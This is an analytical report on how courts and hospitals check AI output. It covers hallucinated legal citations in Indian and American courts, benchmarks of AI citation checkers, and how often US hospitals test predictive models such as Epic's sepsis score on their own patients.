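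Tilhari's approach avoids this waste, but it depends heavily on who reviews the case. He had a simple point of law to decide and was willing to research it. A question such as whether a guarantee survives a corporate restructuring could take much longer. The appellate tribunal in the insolvency case could not have applied his test properly, because a body that has not noticed the fake precedents cannot judge whether they mattered. Deciding on the merits is probably better for the parties when appeal judges are careful and have time. Automatic voiding is safer if they tend to restate the ruling below, though it sends more cases back to courts that may already be struggling.

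A strict rule may also tempt parties to delay. The July judgment contains no limit like the forfeiture rule in the California pet-custody case, so a party who noticed a fake precedent could argue the merits in the first appeal and raise the fake citation in a second only if the first failed. Nothing suggests that Singh's lawyers did this, but they could have benefited from it under the rule.

It is also hard to distinguish invention from ordinary error. In *Gadiya* the justices treated genuine cases cited for the wrong proposition as an apparent AI hallucination. Lawyers and judges misread cases without AI too, and appeal courts usually just correct the misreading. Wrong citations also predate AI. Tilhari's judgment quotes an English case in which a regulator listed some 27 authorities as untraceable or wrong, and the judge thought that two of them had been criticised unfairly, because one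 had a misspelled name and the other was attributed to the wrong court. If a single invented authority is enough to void a ruling, somebody has to separate such slips from inventions every time.

A presumption might work better than an automatic rule. The higher court would normally set aside a decision that relied on an invented precedent, unless the winning side showed that genuine authority supports every contested point. The bank, which had lawyers and a reason to do the research, would then have had to do it. The drawback is that a rich litigant could show this more easily than a poor one.

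### Who is supposed to do the checking

Both the July rule and Tilhari's test apply only after someone has found a fake precedent. In the Indian cases, the losing party's lawyers found the fakes and the higher courts confirmed them. Extra staff can also find them. In a London case quoted by the Andhra Pradesh High Court, a judge's assistant listed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The High Court's judgment mentions no such help for the junior judge in Vijayawada.

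Having staff to review work does not guarantee that they will catch errors, though. The Supreme Court describes in a footnote how a junior associate at Pinsent Masons, a British law firm, accepted an invented quotation from a statute. The supervising partners missed it, even though the firm had several layers of review and presumably every legal database it needed.

The Supreme Court of India published its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* on 3 June 2026, a month before it decided *Pooja Ramesh Singh*. The regulations would cover every court in the country, as well as tribunals and statutory commissions that decide cases. Officers who use AI would be solely responsible for their decisions and could not plead hallucination as an excuse. They would have to take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it. The draft also provides for training,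 an AI incident database and an authority to verify AI content.

The draft would let the responsible officer skip verification by recording reasons in writing, an exception that is hard to reconcile with the July judgment. A judge who used it and unknowingly cited an invented case would have followed the regulations, but the decision would still be void. The chief justice of each High Court would also choose when the rules take effect in that court and the courts and tribunals under it, so trial judges in one state might have to verify AI output long before those in another.

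According to the Supreme Court Observer, the draft sets up oversight for courts, tribunals and commissions but names no equivalent supervisor for officers who decide cases inside government departments, like the official in Surat. The Observer suggests that these officers trace every authority to an authenticated database, check that the relevant paragraph supports the point it is cited for, and record how they used AI. These steps would catch all the faults in the table above, but officers would have to read each case.

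Public comment on the draft closed on 15 July, and in September the justices in *Gadiya* described the regulations as "yet to be finalised". In late November, a report on AI in Indian courts by the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) still called them a draft. Meanwhile, courts have continued to receive invented judgments. LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Flags AI-Generated Fake Judgments In Compilation Filed By Party* (2026) reports that a compilation of cases submitted to the Supreme Court in October on the appellants' behalf allegedly contained nonexistent judgments generated by AI.

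## Who files invented citations in American courts, and who can check them

The Georgia and California appeals show how an invented citation can get past a judge, but a handful of cases cannot show who files most invented citations. To study that, researchers mostly use a database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, started in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases worldwide in late November 2026. According to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, and most of the American lawyers in the database work alone or in small firms.

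The database includes only errors that somebody caught, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that errors are concentrated among filers with the least help.

### What the database counts

Charlotin includes a decision in his database if the court found or at least implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. He generally leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions he calls judgment calls. He also excludes fake citations with no link to AI and those that a lawyer corrected before the judge wrote about them. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

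Charlotin told Robert that he does not think there are many cases, "all things considered". Clio, which sells software to law firms, makes the same point in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, comparing 955 American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, or about one in 41,000. But many lawsuits end without anyone filing a brief that cites case law, and most briefs in this period were probably written with little or no help from AI. The share of AI-drafted briefs with an invented case must therefore be a good deal higher than that rate, though nobody knows how much higher.

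Charlotin's count of new cases has been falling, with 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools. That may be right, but he finds cases through referrals and searches, so the counts for recent quarters could still grow. The errors may also be becoming harder to spot. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, as observing in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes". Such a shift would lower the count even if briefs were no more accurate.

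### Are small firms worse at checking?

Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, looked up the lawyers in 114 American cases from the database that were decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. The lawyers came from 129 firms and public offices.

| Size of practice | Number in the sample |
|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 |
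| 101 to 700 lawyers | 5 |
| More than 1,000 lawyers | 2 |
| Government offices | 2 |

Practices with up to 25 lawyers make up 90 percent of the total. Most law firms are small, so small firms would make up most of the table even if all lawyers were equally careless. Judging whether small firms check their work less carefully requires comparing the 90 percent with the share of brief-writing lawyers who work in firms of that size. Pfefferkorn describes the profession as "dominated by small and solo practices" but gives no number.

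The answer depends heavily on that number. If practices with up to 25 lawyers employ three quarters of the private lawyers who file briefs, a lawyer in one of those practices would be about 3.5 times as likely to appear in the sample as a lawyer in a bigger firm, leaving out the two government offices. If they employ 90 percent, the two would be almost equally likely to appear. The true share is probably higher than a headcount of the profession would suggest, because many lawyers at large firms draft contracts and never file a brief.

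Even a real difference could have causes other than weak checking. Small firms may rely more on general chatbots, which have no built-in link to a legal database. The AI tool is known in only 34 of the 114 cases, 18 of which involve some version of ChatGPT. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) also reports that chatbots were the usual source of the errors, for both lawyers and self-represented people. But six of the 34 cases involved AI tools from Westlaw and three involved tools from LexisNexis, the two big subscription databases, so those lawyers had apparently paid for a way to check their citations.

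Large firms do not seem to avoid trouble by avoiding AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, law students working at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work in 2026. Many of them work at large firms. If their mistakes rarely reach a judge, the more likely reasons are that they use better tools or that someone senior catches the mistakes first. Senior review would be evidence for the value of oversight capacity, but Pfefferkorn's data cannot separate its effect from that of better tools.

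Detection bias also complicates the comparison, because it could make small firms look worse or better than they are. Plaintiffs' lawyers filed the faulty document in 64 of the 114 cases and defendants' lawyers in 35. A small firm that sues a company will often face a larger firm with the staff to look up every citation, so its errors are more likely to be caught. But when two overworked solo lawyers oppose each other, an invented case is more likely to go unnoticed.

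The few exceptions in the sample include K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan, each with more than 1,000 lawyers. In England, the international firm Pinsent Masons had to answer in *Cork v. Smith* (2026) for an associate's invented quotation from a statute, which its partners had missed. According to LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026), the firm and three of its solicitors now face a referral to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, the profession's regulator. Lawyers at these firms had colleagues, databases and money, but the errors still reached a court. Such resources may still make a difference, since large firms file a great many briefs and only a count of those briefs would show how rare these failures are.

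Five lawyers appear in more than one case in Pfefferkorn's sample, and all five work alone or in small firms, which does suggest weak oversight in small practices. One of them, a family-court lawyer, appears in four cases within 30 days. A large firm would presumably have put someone else in charge of that lawyer's filings after the first case, but a solo practitioner has no colleague with the authority to do so.

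The 90 percent figure is compatible with small firms being several times worse than large ones, or hardly worse. Checking a random sample of briefs from firms of each size would narrow that range.

### People without lawyers

The evidence is stronger for self-represented litigants, whom American courts call "pro se". Pfefferkorn left them out of her main analysis but counted 160 of their cases in the same download, against 114 for lawyers, which is 58 percent of the combined total. Of the 50 most recent decisions in Charlotin's database in early April 2026, 35 concerned self-represented litigants and 15 lawyers.

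Shah and Levy (2026) calculate in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that people represented themselves in 16.8 percent of civil cases filed in federal court in fiscal year 2025, excluding prisoners' cases. This is only a rough base rate for the database, which also covers state courts, where self-representation is more common. Still, the gap between the two percentages is wide enough that self-represented people very probably file more invented citations per case than lawyers do.

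Some of the gap may come from better detection. In fiscal 2025, both sides lacked a lawyer in only about 1,100 of some 44,000 federal cases with a self-represented party. In nearly all the others, the opposing lawyer had the skill and the motive to look up whatever the self-represented party cited. This is less true in state courts, where two neighbours may argue over a fence without lawyers, and only the judge and the judge's staff can be expected to notice an invented case. The database is therefore likely to miss the most errors in cases where neither party can check citations.

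Penalties also differ between lawyers and people who represent themselves. A court can make a lawyer pay without affecting the client's claim. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, a federal court in Alabama ordered costs of $35,603, publicly reprimanded the lawyer and disqualified that lawyer from the case. People without a lawyer may lose the case itself. In April 2026, the Oregon Court of Appeals dismissed Kelly Bartholomew's challenge to a decision of the state's Public Utility Commission because of fabricated citations. Many courts only issue a warning.

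### The load on federal courts

If a filer doesn't check an invented citation, the opponent and the court have to. Whether they can keep up depends partly on how much else is filed, which Shah and Levy have measured for the federal courts. Between fiscal years 2005 and 2022, people representing themselves consistently accounted for about 11 percent of civil cases, excluding prisoners. Their share then rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025, and the number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490. Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs, mostly in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where people already often represented themselves. Patent and insurance cases barely changed.

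Shah and Levy also counted entries on the docket, the court's running log of each case. Every motion or reply from either side adds an entry, as does every order and scheduled hearing. They counted only the entries from each case's first 180 days and left out cases newer than that, because newer cases have had less time to accumulate entries. In the 54 of 94 federal districts with complete data, self-represented cases produced 158 percent more entries per court in the second quarter of 2025 than they had on average before ChatGPT.

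That number describes a single quarter, the latest that could be measured, and the average increase since late 2022 was 64 percent. It also reflects both more cases and more entries per case. Entries per self-represented case rose 38 percent, from 16.9 to 23.3, so the number of cases per court must have grown by about 87 percent (2.58 divided by 1.38). Most of the increase therefore comes from there being more cases. Entries per case also rose in cases handled by lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5.

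A 158 percent increase in docket entries also does not mean 158 percent more work for a judge, because a scheduling notice takes a minute and a contested motion can take days. The self-represented cases took no longer to finish than before. The courts may have had spare capacity, or each filing may now get less attention. Less attention would let invented citations pass more easily, but a docket count does not measure how carefully anyone reads the filings.

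Shah and Levy call their paper descriptive and do not claim to show that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that they still rely too heavily on AI to explain it. It notes that filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, and that households were falling behind on their debts in those years. People in debt get sued and can't afford a lawyer. In 2025, federal agencies also cut back on enforcing consumer and civil rights law, which left more people to sue for themselves.

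Neither alternative fits the data very well. If debt were the main cause, the number of defendants without a lawyer should have risen, but it fell from an average of 4,650 a year to 3,896. Debt may matter more in state courts, where most debt collection suits are filed. The retreat from enforcement could explain some of the jump in 2025, but the share had already risen by about three percentage points in the previous fiscal year. AI remains the most plausible main cause, though the economy and politics probably contributed.

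The Georgetown critique is stronger on AI detectors. Shah and Levy ran one, Pangram, on 200 randomly chosen complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from each year. It flagged 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1 percent of those from 2023, and 18 percent of those from early 2026. The critique notes that the benchmark behind Pangram's reputation did not cover legal text and that such tools can mistake the writing of non-native speakers for AI text. The near-zero rate before 2023 is fairly good evidence that false alarms are rare, but it doesn't show how much AI text Pangram misses. The critique also assumes that self-represented people wrote the complaints, but the sample includes complaints by lawyers and probably overrepresents them.

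Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from November 2026, shows more clearly how uncertain these levels are. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County in California. The Stanford researchers then calibrated their detectors on filings from Charlotin's database that judges had already found to contain hallucinations. They estimated that almost none of the county's complaints were drafted with AI assistance in 2022, compared with more than a third of those they examined in 2026. The upward trend holds up, but any exact percentage deserves some suspicion.

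Courts might reasonably give less time to the new cases if more of them are hopeless. Shah and Levy found little change in how self-represented cases end. Among those resolved within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before and 63 percent after, and settlements rose from 20 to 23 percent. *The New Pro Se*, which analyses about 2.8 million federal filings, finds a similar overall rise in self-representation. But in civil rights and some other statutory cases, it finds that complaints that looked AI-written were more likely to be dismissed than the rest, and their cases ended sooner.

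The two findings can both be true. *The New Pro Se* flagged a net 13.9 percent of complaints as AI-written, too few to shift the overall figures much. The flagged complaints also came disproportionately from people filing for the first time, who might have done badly with or without AI. But those complaints contained more citations, which matters more for the problem of invented law, because inexperienced filers are submitting documents with more to check.

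### Can software check the citations?

AI might be able to check citations as well as produce them. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a test of this called LePhantomCite. It contains 1,300 short excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 have an error. A thousand excerpts come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and the researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 are statements by older LLMs about what a case decided, which they checked by hand against Westlaw.

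The five types of error are taken from real court filings. The table gives an example of each type and the share of those errors that two AI systems found. Both systems could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project.

| Type of error | Example | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A volume and page that lead to no case | 100% | 93.5% |
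| Mismatched case name | *Boone v. Vinson* given with the citation of *Cinel v. Connick* | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page reference | Page 511 in place of page 514 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | One or two words of a quotation replaced with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | A real case cited for something it does not hold | 83.2% | 66.4% |

GPT-5 found 84.4 percent of the errors with search tools and 58.2 percent without them. Only 40.8 percent of the passages it flagged contained errors, so it raised about three false alarms for every two errors it found. Claude Code, a commercial agent running a newer model, found 62.8 percent of the errors, and 76.1 percent of the passages it flagged contained errors. A clerk with time to spare might prefer GPT-5's longer list, but a busy one may find Claude Code's shorter list more useful, even though it misses more errors.

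The perfect scores on non-existent citations are slightly inflated. To be sure that those citations were false, the researchers used names of law reports that do not exist, and real hallucinations tend to be more plausible. The results are still encouraging, because GPT-5 also found every citation with a mismatched name. LePhantomCite would put the fake *Marriage of Twigg* from the California pet-custody case in that category, since it carried another case's volume and page. Full briefs will be harder to check. The median excerpt has two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000, and GPT-5 ran out of its allotted 30 steps on 29.5 percent of the excerpts.

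Both systems had the most trouble with wrong page references, mainly because official page numbers originate with commercial publishers and free copies of an opinion often lack them. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, an earlier account of the work by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, reported that GPT-5 caught 82.8 percent of errors overall but only 18.2 percent of wrong page references. The later figure of 52.8 percent is much better, but it still misses nearly half. In one case the agent confirmed a page by finding other documents on the web that happened to show the page breaks, which was resourceful, but no one should have to depend on it.

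A wrong page number slows every other check, though it rarely misstates the law. Some judges also insist on page references, and a federal court in Ohio has warned that it would disregard case citations without them. A litigant who uses only free sources may be unable to supply the page number or check one that a chatbot supplied.

About one in ten of the citations that the researchers extracted from the original briefs were missing from CourtListener, though most of these were genuine cases cited by Westlaw or Lexis number. A person who searches for such a case and finds nothing cannot tell whether it is fake or just behind a paywall. AI systems have the same difficulty. When a genuine citation in the test was missing from CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged it as an error 65.9 percent of the time, GPT-5 25 percent and Claude Code 10.9 percent.

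A second benchmark suggests how much difference the full text makes. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models complete decisions of New York's highest court and asked whether each of 3,396 claims about them was supported, contradicted or absent. The best models were right up to 97 percent of the time. They were worse at noticing that a decision did not address a point than at noticing that it contradicted the claim. That weakness matters because a chatbot makes this kind of error when it cites a real case for something the case never discusses. Still, checking a claim against a decision that has been supplied is much easier than finding the decision.

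### How often free chatbots invent cases

Liu and colleagues also measured how often ChatGPT makes citation errors. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive models from its free tier and checked more than 8,000 citations. Around a quarter of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fake. The rate fell to 1.23 percent for the best version of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These figures cover only invented cases and mismatched names, so the full error rate would be higher.

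If errors occur independently, a brief with 20 citations has about a 74 percent chance of containing at least one fake at an error rate of 6.57 percent, and a 22 percent chance at 1.23 percent. Newer models also include more citations in each document and cite less famous cases, which take longer to look up.

This seems to conflict with Charlotin's view that his count fell because models improved. The timing may explain the conflict, since the experiment stops at the end of 2025 and the decline began in 2026. The models that people use for free may have improved since GPT-5.1, people may have become more careful, or more of the fake citations may be going undetected. Repeating the 92 requests on current free models would take little effort and would help settle the question.

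### Free case law, screening and guidance

Liu and colleagues recommend free public access to court opinions, with official page numbers. Opinions are in the public domain, but the federal courts' system charges by the page and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. In Canada, a nonprofit called CanLII publishes judgments from all the country's courts for free. An Ontario tribunal has remarked that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII", but an American judge cannot fairly expect the same check from someone without a database subscription.

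Free access to case law helps only people who know they need to check. In March 2026 the Supreme Court of British Columbia struck out part of a self-represented litigant's brief in *Galang v. Canada* because of a fabricated case that a search of CanLII, a free database, could have exposed. American courts have found that many self-represented people do not know a chatbot can make up a case. The lawyers who used Westlaw's AI and still filed fake citations presumably had access to Westlaw and could have checked them there.

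Screening documents when they arrive would not depend on the filer's knowledge. The nearest working example comes from Los Angeles, where Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an AI assistant for reviewing default judgments. A court grants these when a defendant never responds, so no opponent is there to spot mistakes. The researchers audited 188 debt collection cases that had ended in default judgments and found that 4 percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment and another 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced it. On the checks that required the most searching through documents, the assistant cut reviewers' errors by up to 62 percent and their time by up to 34 percent. The assistant was not checking citations, but the results show that such a tool can help an overstretched court.

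Citation screening would work best if it started with the simplest check, whether the case exists, and told the filer about a problem before the document reached the judge. Automatic rejection would be a mistake because a tool that relied on a free database would flag many genuine cases, and a self-represented person could not easily prove that a case behind a paywall is real. A court employee with a Westlaw account could check a flagged case in a minute or two. Somebody has to pay for that employee, but the court already bears a less visible expense when a judge spends an afternoon looking for a case that does not exist.

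Guidance costs the least. Courts already publish handbooks for people without lawyers, but Liu and colleagues note that New Jersey's, from December 2024, for example, does not mention AI, hallucinations or the penalties for fake citations. There is some reason to doubt that warnings work, since dozens of lawyers filed fake citations after the American Bar Association issued a formal warning in July 2024. But lawyers already knew they had to read what they cite. People representing themselves may not know this, so a plain warning on the filing page, with a link to a free search tool, could plausibly help them more. No court seems to have tested this, though comparing courthouses with and without the warning would not be difficult.

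Heavier fines are the usual alternative, and they suit lawyers better than people who did not know about the risk. Liu and colleagues worry that large penalties, without a reliable way to check citations, will drive self-represented people away from AI when they may have the most to gain from it. They would also like the companies that run free chatbots to build in citation checks. That is probably the most promising idea for the people who are hardest to reach, because it needs no court funding and works for people who have never seen a court's handbook. However, the same gaps in the free databases would limit these checks, so a chatbot that could not confirm a case would have to tell the user or leave the case out.

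## American hospitals that use predictive models without local testing

A hospital's risk score is harder to check than a legal citation, which anyone with access to a legal database can look up. If a model rates a patient as unlikely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the patient develops it the next day, the model may be bad, or the patient may be one of the few whom a good model misses. A doctor needs the records of many patients to tell which. The main check on such a model is therefore local evaluation, which means testing it on data from the institution that will use it. Many American hospitals skip this for at least some of their models, and hospitals outside larger health systems skip it most often.

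### Why accuracy changes between hospitals

A predictive model turns a patient's record into a score. Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of hospital records software, offers a sepsis model that scores patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, using data such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. When the score passes a threshold, the software alerts the staff. Other models predict which patients will return after discharge or miss an appointment.

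The same model can do well in one hospital and badly in another because the patients differ. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that sepsis is harder to predict when it begins during a hospital stay than when the patient already has it on arrival. Sepsis is therefore harder to predict at a referral centre full of very sick patients than at a community hospital.

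A model's performance also depends on hospital workflow, because the model can only use what staff have already recorded. Epic's current sepsis model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is back. At the University of Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and without a blood count, compared with 10 percent at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

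Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained simple models to predict deaths in intensive care at ten hospitals and tested each model at the others. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. AUROC typically fell by only 0.018 when a model was moved to another hospital, and some models improved, but models from the hospital with the most data typically lost 0.087. The share of deaths the models missed also differed between racial groups, typically by about 9 percentage points. Overall accuracy did not indicate where this happened, so a hospital has to test for bias separately.

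### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 percent, although it raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalisations. About one alert in eight was correct. Doctors recognised most sepsis cases in time without the model. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients had an alert and had not received timely antibiotics, so the model could have helped at most 7 percent of them.

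Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 when Michigan researchers tested it. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes. The researchers considered that definition too imprecise to be useful to doctors. Patel and colleagues found a similar AUROC of 0.65 when they pooled three studies of the model. In one of those studies, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals.

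Epic began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper came out, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. It uses an international clinical definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. The first version had fixed weights for every hospital, but a hospital can tune the new one on data from its own past patients.

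Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new model did better at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. But a hospital still needs local data to choose the score that triggers an alert. The score at which the new model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed more cases than it expected if it had used Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's.

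All four systems had tuned the model before using it, so their results may not apply to hospitals that run it untuned. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends tuning on at least 35,000 hospital or emergency visits, which a small hospital could take many years to collect. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

### Which hospitals test their models

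The best-known national figures come from *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Health Affairs, January 2025), in which Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) reports that 65 percent of the hospitals used predictive models, and that 79 percent of those got models from their records vendor. Of the hospitals using models, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44 percent had tested them for bias.

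Testing was more common at hospitals that had higher operating margins, belonged to health systems, or built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Rural hospitals and critical access hospitals (a federal category for very small hospitals far from any other) were less likely to use models at all.

The 61 percent appears to count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) covered the same survey and the next one in a federal report, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. They put that group at 63 percent in 2023 and found that another 17 percent tested some or a few. By 2024, the share testing all or most of their models had risen from 63 to 71 percent for accuracy and from 44 to 57 percent for bias,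 but the gap between kinds of hospital had widened.

| Share of users testing all or most models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Members of health systems | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Critical access hospitals | 59% | 59% | 41% | 47% |
| Other hospitals | 63% | 74% | 45% | 60% |
| Rural hospitals | 57% | 60% | 37% | 50% |
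| Urban hospitals | 65% | 75% | 47% | 61% |

Only about 170 independent hospitals with models responded in 2024, so the fall in their rate of accuracy testing from 44 to 41 percent could easily be due to chance. The rise among system members is much less likely to be, and it widened the difference between the two groups from 22 to 35 percentage points.

The survey may overstate system members' lead in local testing, because its question covered tests on data "from your hospital or health system". A small rural member could truthfully answer yes if its parent had tested the model on patients at a big city hospital. Another 15 percent of users in 2024 did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. That is a little worrying, because the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

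Independent hospitals test their predictive models least, but they are also less likely to use them, so they probably do not account for most of the untested models. In 2024, 37 percent of independent hospitals used predictive models, and 59 percent of those users did not report testing all or most of them. These users made up about 22 percent of all independent hospitals. Among hospitals that belong to a system, 86 percent used models and 24 percent of those users did not report testing all or most of them, or about 21 percent of all system members. The share is also about 21 percent for both critical access hospitals and other hospitals. Since roughly seven in ten hospitals belong to a system, most hospitals that rely on largely untested models do too.

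In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that critical access hospitals in the 2025 survey were 8 percentage points less likely than comparable hospitals to use predictive models, but about as likely to use generative AI, mostly for writing up consultations. The paper has no figures on local testing, so 2024 is the latest year for which the gap in testing can be measured.

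### What a small hospital can measure

Money and staff explain part of the difference, but a small hospital with plenty of both would still lack patients. Suppose a model truly catches 60 percent of sepsis cases. A hospital that tests it on n cases will get a result within about

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

of the true figure 95 percent of the time. In the 2026 study, 3.3 percent of visits involved sepsis, which gives a rough idea of how many visits each test would take.

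| Sepsis cases | 95% interval around 60% | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about ±30 points | 300 |
| 40 | about ±15 points | 1,200 |
| 370 | about ±5 points | 11,200 |
| 2,000 | about ±2 points | 61,000 |

A hospital with 1,200 visits a year would get 40 cases. Its result could easily be anywhere from 45 to 75 percent, so the hospital could not tell a mediocre model from a good one. Measuring to within 5 points would take more than nine years, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model by then. Testing for bias is harder because the groups are smaller. If 10 of the 40 patients belong to a minority group, the margin of error for that group is about 30 points either way. Small samples also limit researchers. Singh and colleagues had data from 179 hospitals but compared only the ten largest individually, to have enough examples from each.

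A small test is still worth running because it can expose a gross failure. A model as poor as Epic's first version would catch about 13 of the 40 cases, and the interval around that result runs from 18 to 47 percent, well below 60 percent. False alarms are easier to measure because nearly every patient without sepsis counts towards the estimate. With 1,160 such patients, the hospital could measure its false alarm rate to within about 2 percentage points. Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff. A small hospital could learn from a year of this how many alerts to expect, though not exactly how many cases the model would miss.

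### Missing tests and harm to patients

The surveys measure whether hospitals check their models, but they don't measure harm to patients, and an untested model may still work well. Epic's deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 in outside tests, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. Some models may also work better in small hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* quotes researchers who suggest, based on the nine-hospital study of the first version, that sepsis models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients. The 2026 results are consistent with this, since the new model performed worst at the two large referral centres.

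Testing a model may also change very little. Michigan's researchers published poor results for the model in June 2021, but the university hospital kept using the first version for its alerts until it switched to the second in November 2024. The hospital may have had decent reasons to wait, such as the lack of a better model that fitted into Epic's software. But a survey would count Michigan as a hospital that tests, even though its patients had the same model as patients elsewhere for more than three years after the results were published.

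Neither Nong and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues link testing to patient outcomes, and the 2026 validation was not designed to measure deaths. A study that did so would have to separate the effect of testing from the effect of wealth, because hospitals that test are also richer and may treat sepsis better anyway. It could track deaths and treatment delays as hospitals move from the first version of Epic's sepsis model to the second, and compare hospitals that tune and test the new version with similar ones that don't. The result would also depend on whether front-line clinicians act on the alerts.

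Local testing can prevent some harms that accuracy figures don't show. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes a scheduling tool that used ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict which patients would miss an appointment, then double-booked their slots. Patients who did turn up could therefore get less time with a doctor. Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, noticed this, and the health system offered those patients flexible times and help with transport instead. Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were less likely to test models used for billing and outpatient follow-up than those used for inpatient care, perhaps because they wrongly assume these models carry less risk.

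### Who could do the testing

Shared testing is the most direct way to overcome the shortage of patients. Fifty hospitals with 40 sepsis cases each have 2,000 in total. They would not need to pool their records. The four health systems in the 2026 study each analysed their own data by a common method and shared only the results. But the combined figure would be an average, and each hospital's own result would still be uncertain by about 15 percentage points. Grouping hospitals with similar patients and similar laboratory delays would make the average more relevant to each hospital.

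It is less clear who would pay for testing. Brown University CAHPR, a health policy research centre, puts the average operating margin of independent critical access hospitals at 0.4 percent in 2023. A hospital with so little to spare is unlikely to hire an analyst, especially since every other user of the model would benefit from the results for free. This makes a good case for public money. Richwine and colleagues suggest the federal Rural Health Transformation Program as a possible source of funding and the Health AI Partnership, which already has a network of hospitals, as a source of guidance. Both could help support a shared testing service, but neither provides one yet.

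Nong suggests copying the regional extension centres that the federal government set up to help hospitals and clinics adopt electronic records. Staff at such a centre could set up a silent run, choose a threshold and explain the results for hospitals that have nobody to do this. The government would presumably have to fund the centres again. The centres would supply expertise but not the patients needed for testing, so they would work best alongside shared testing.

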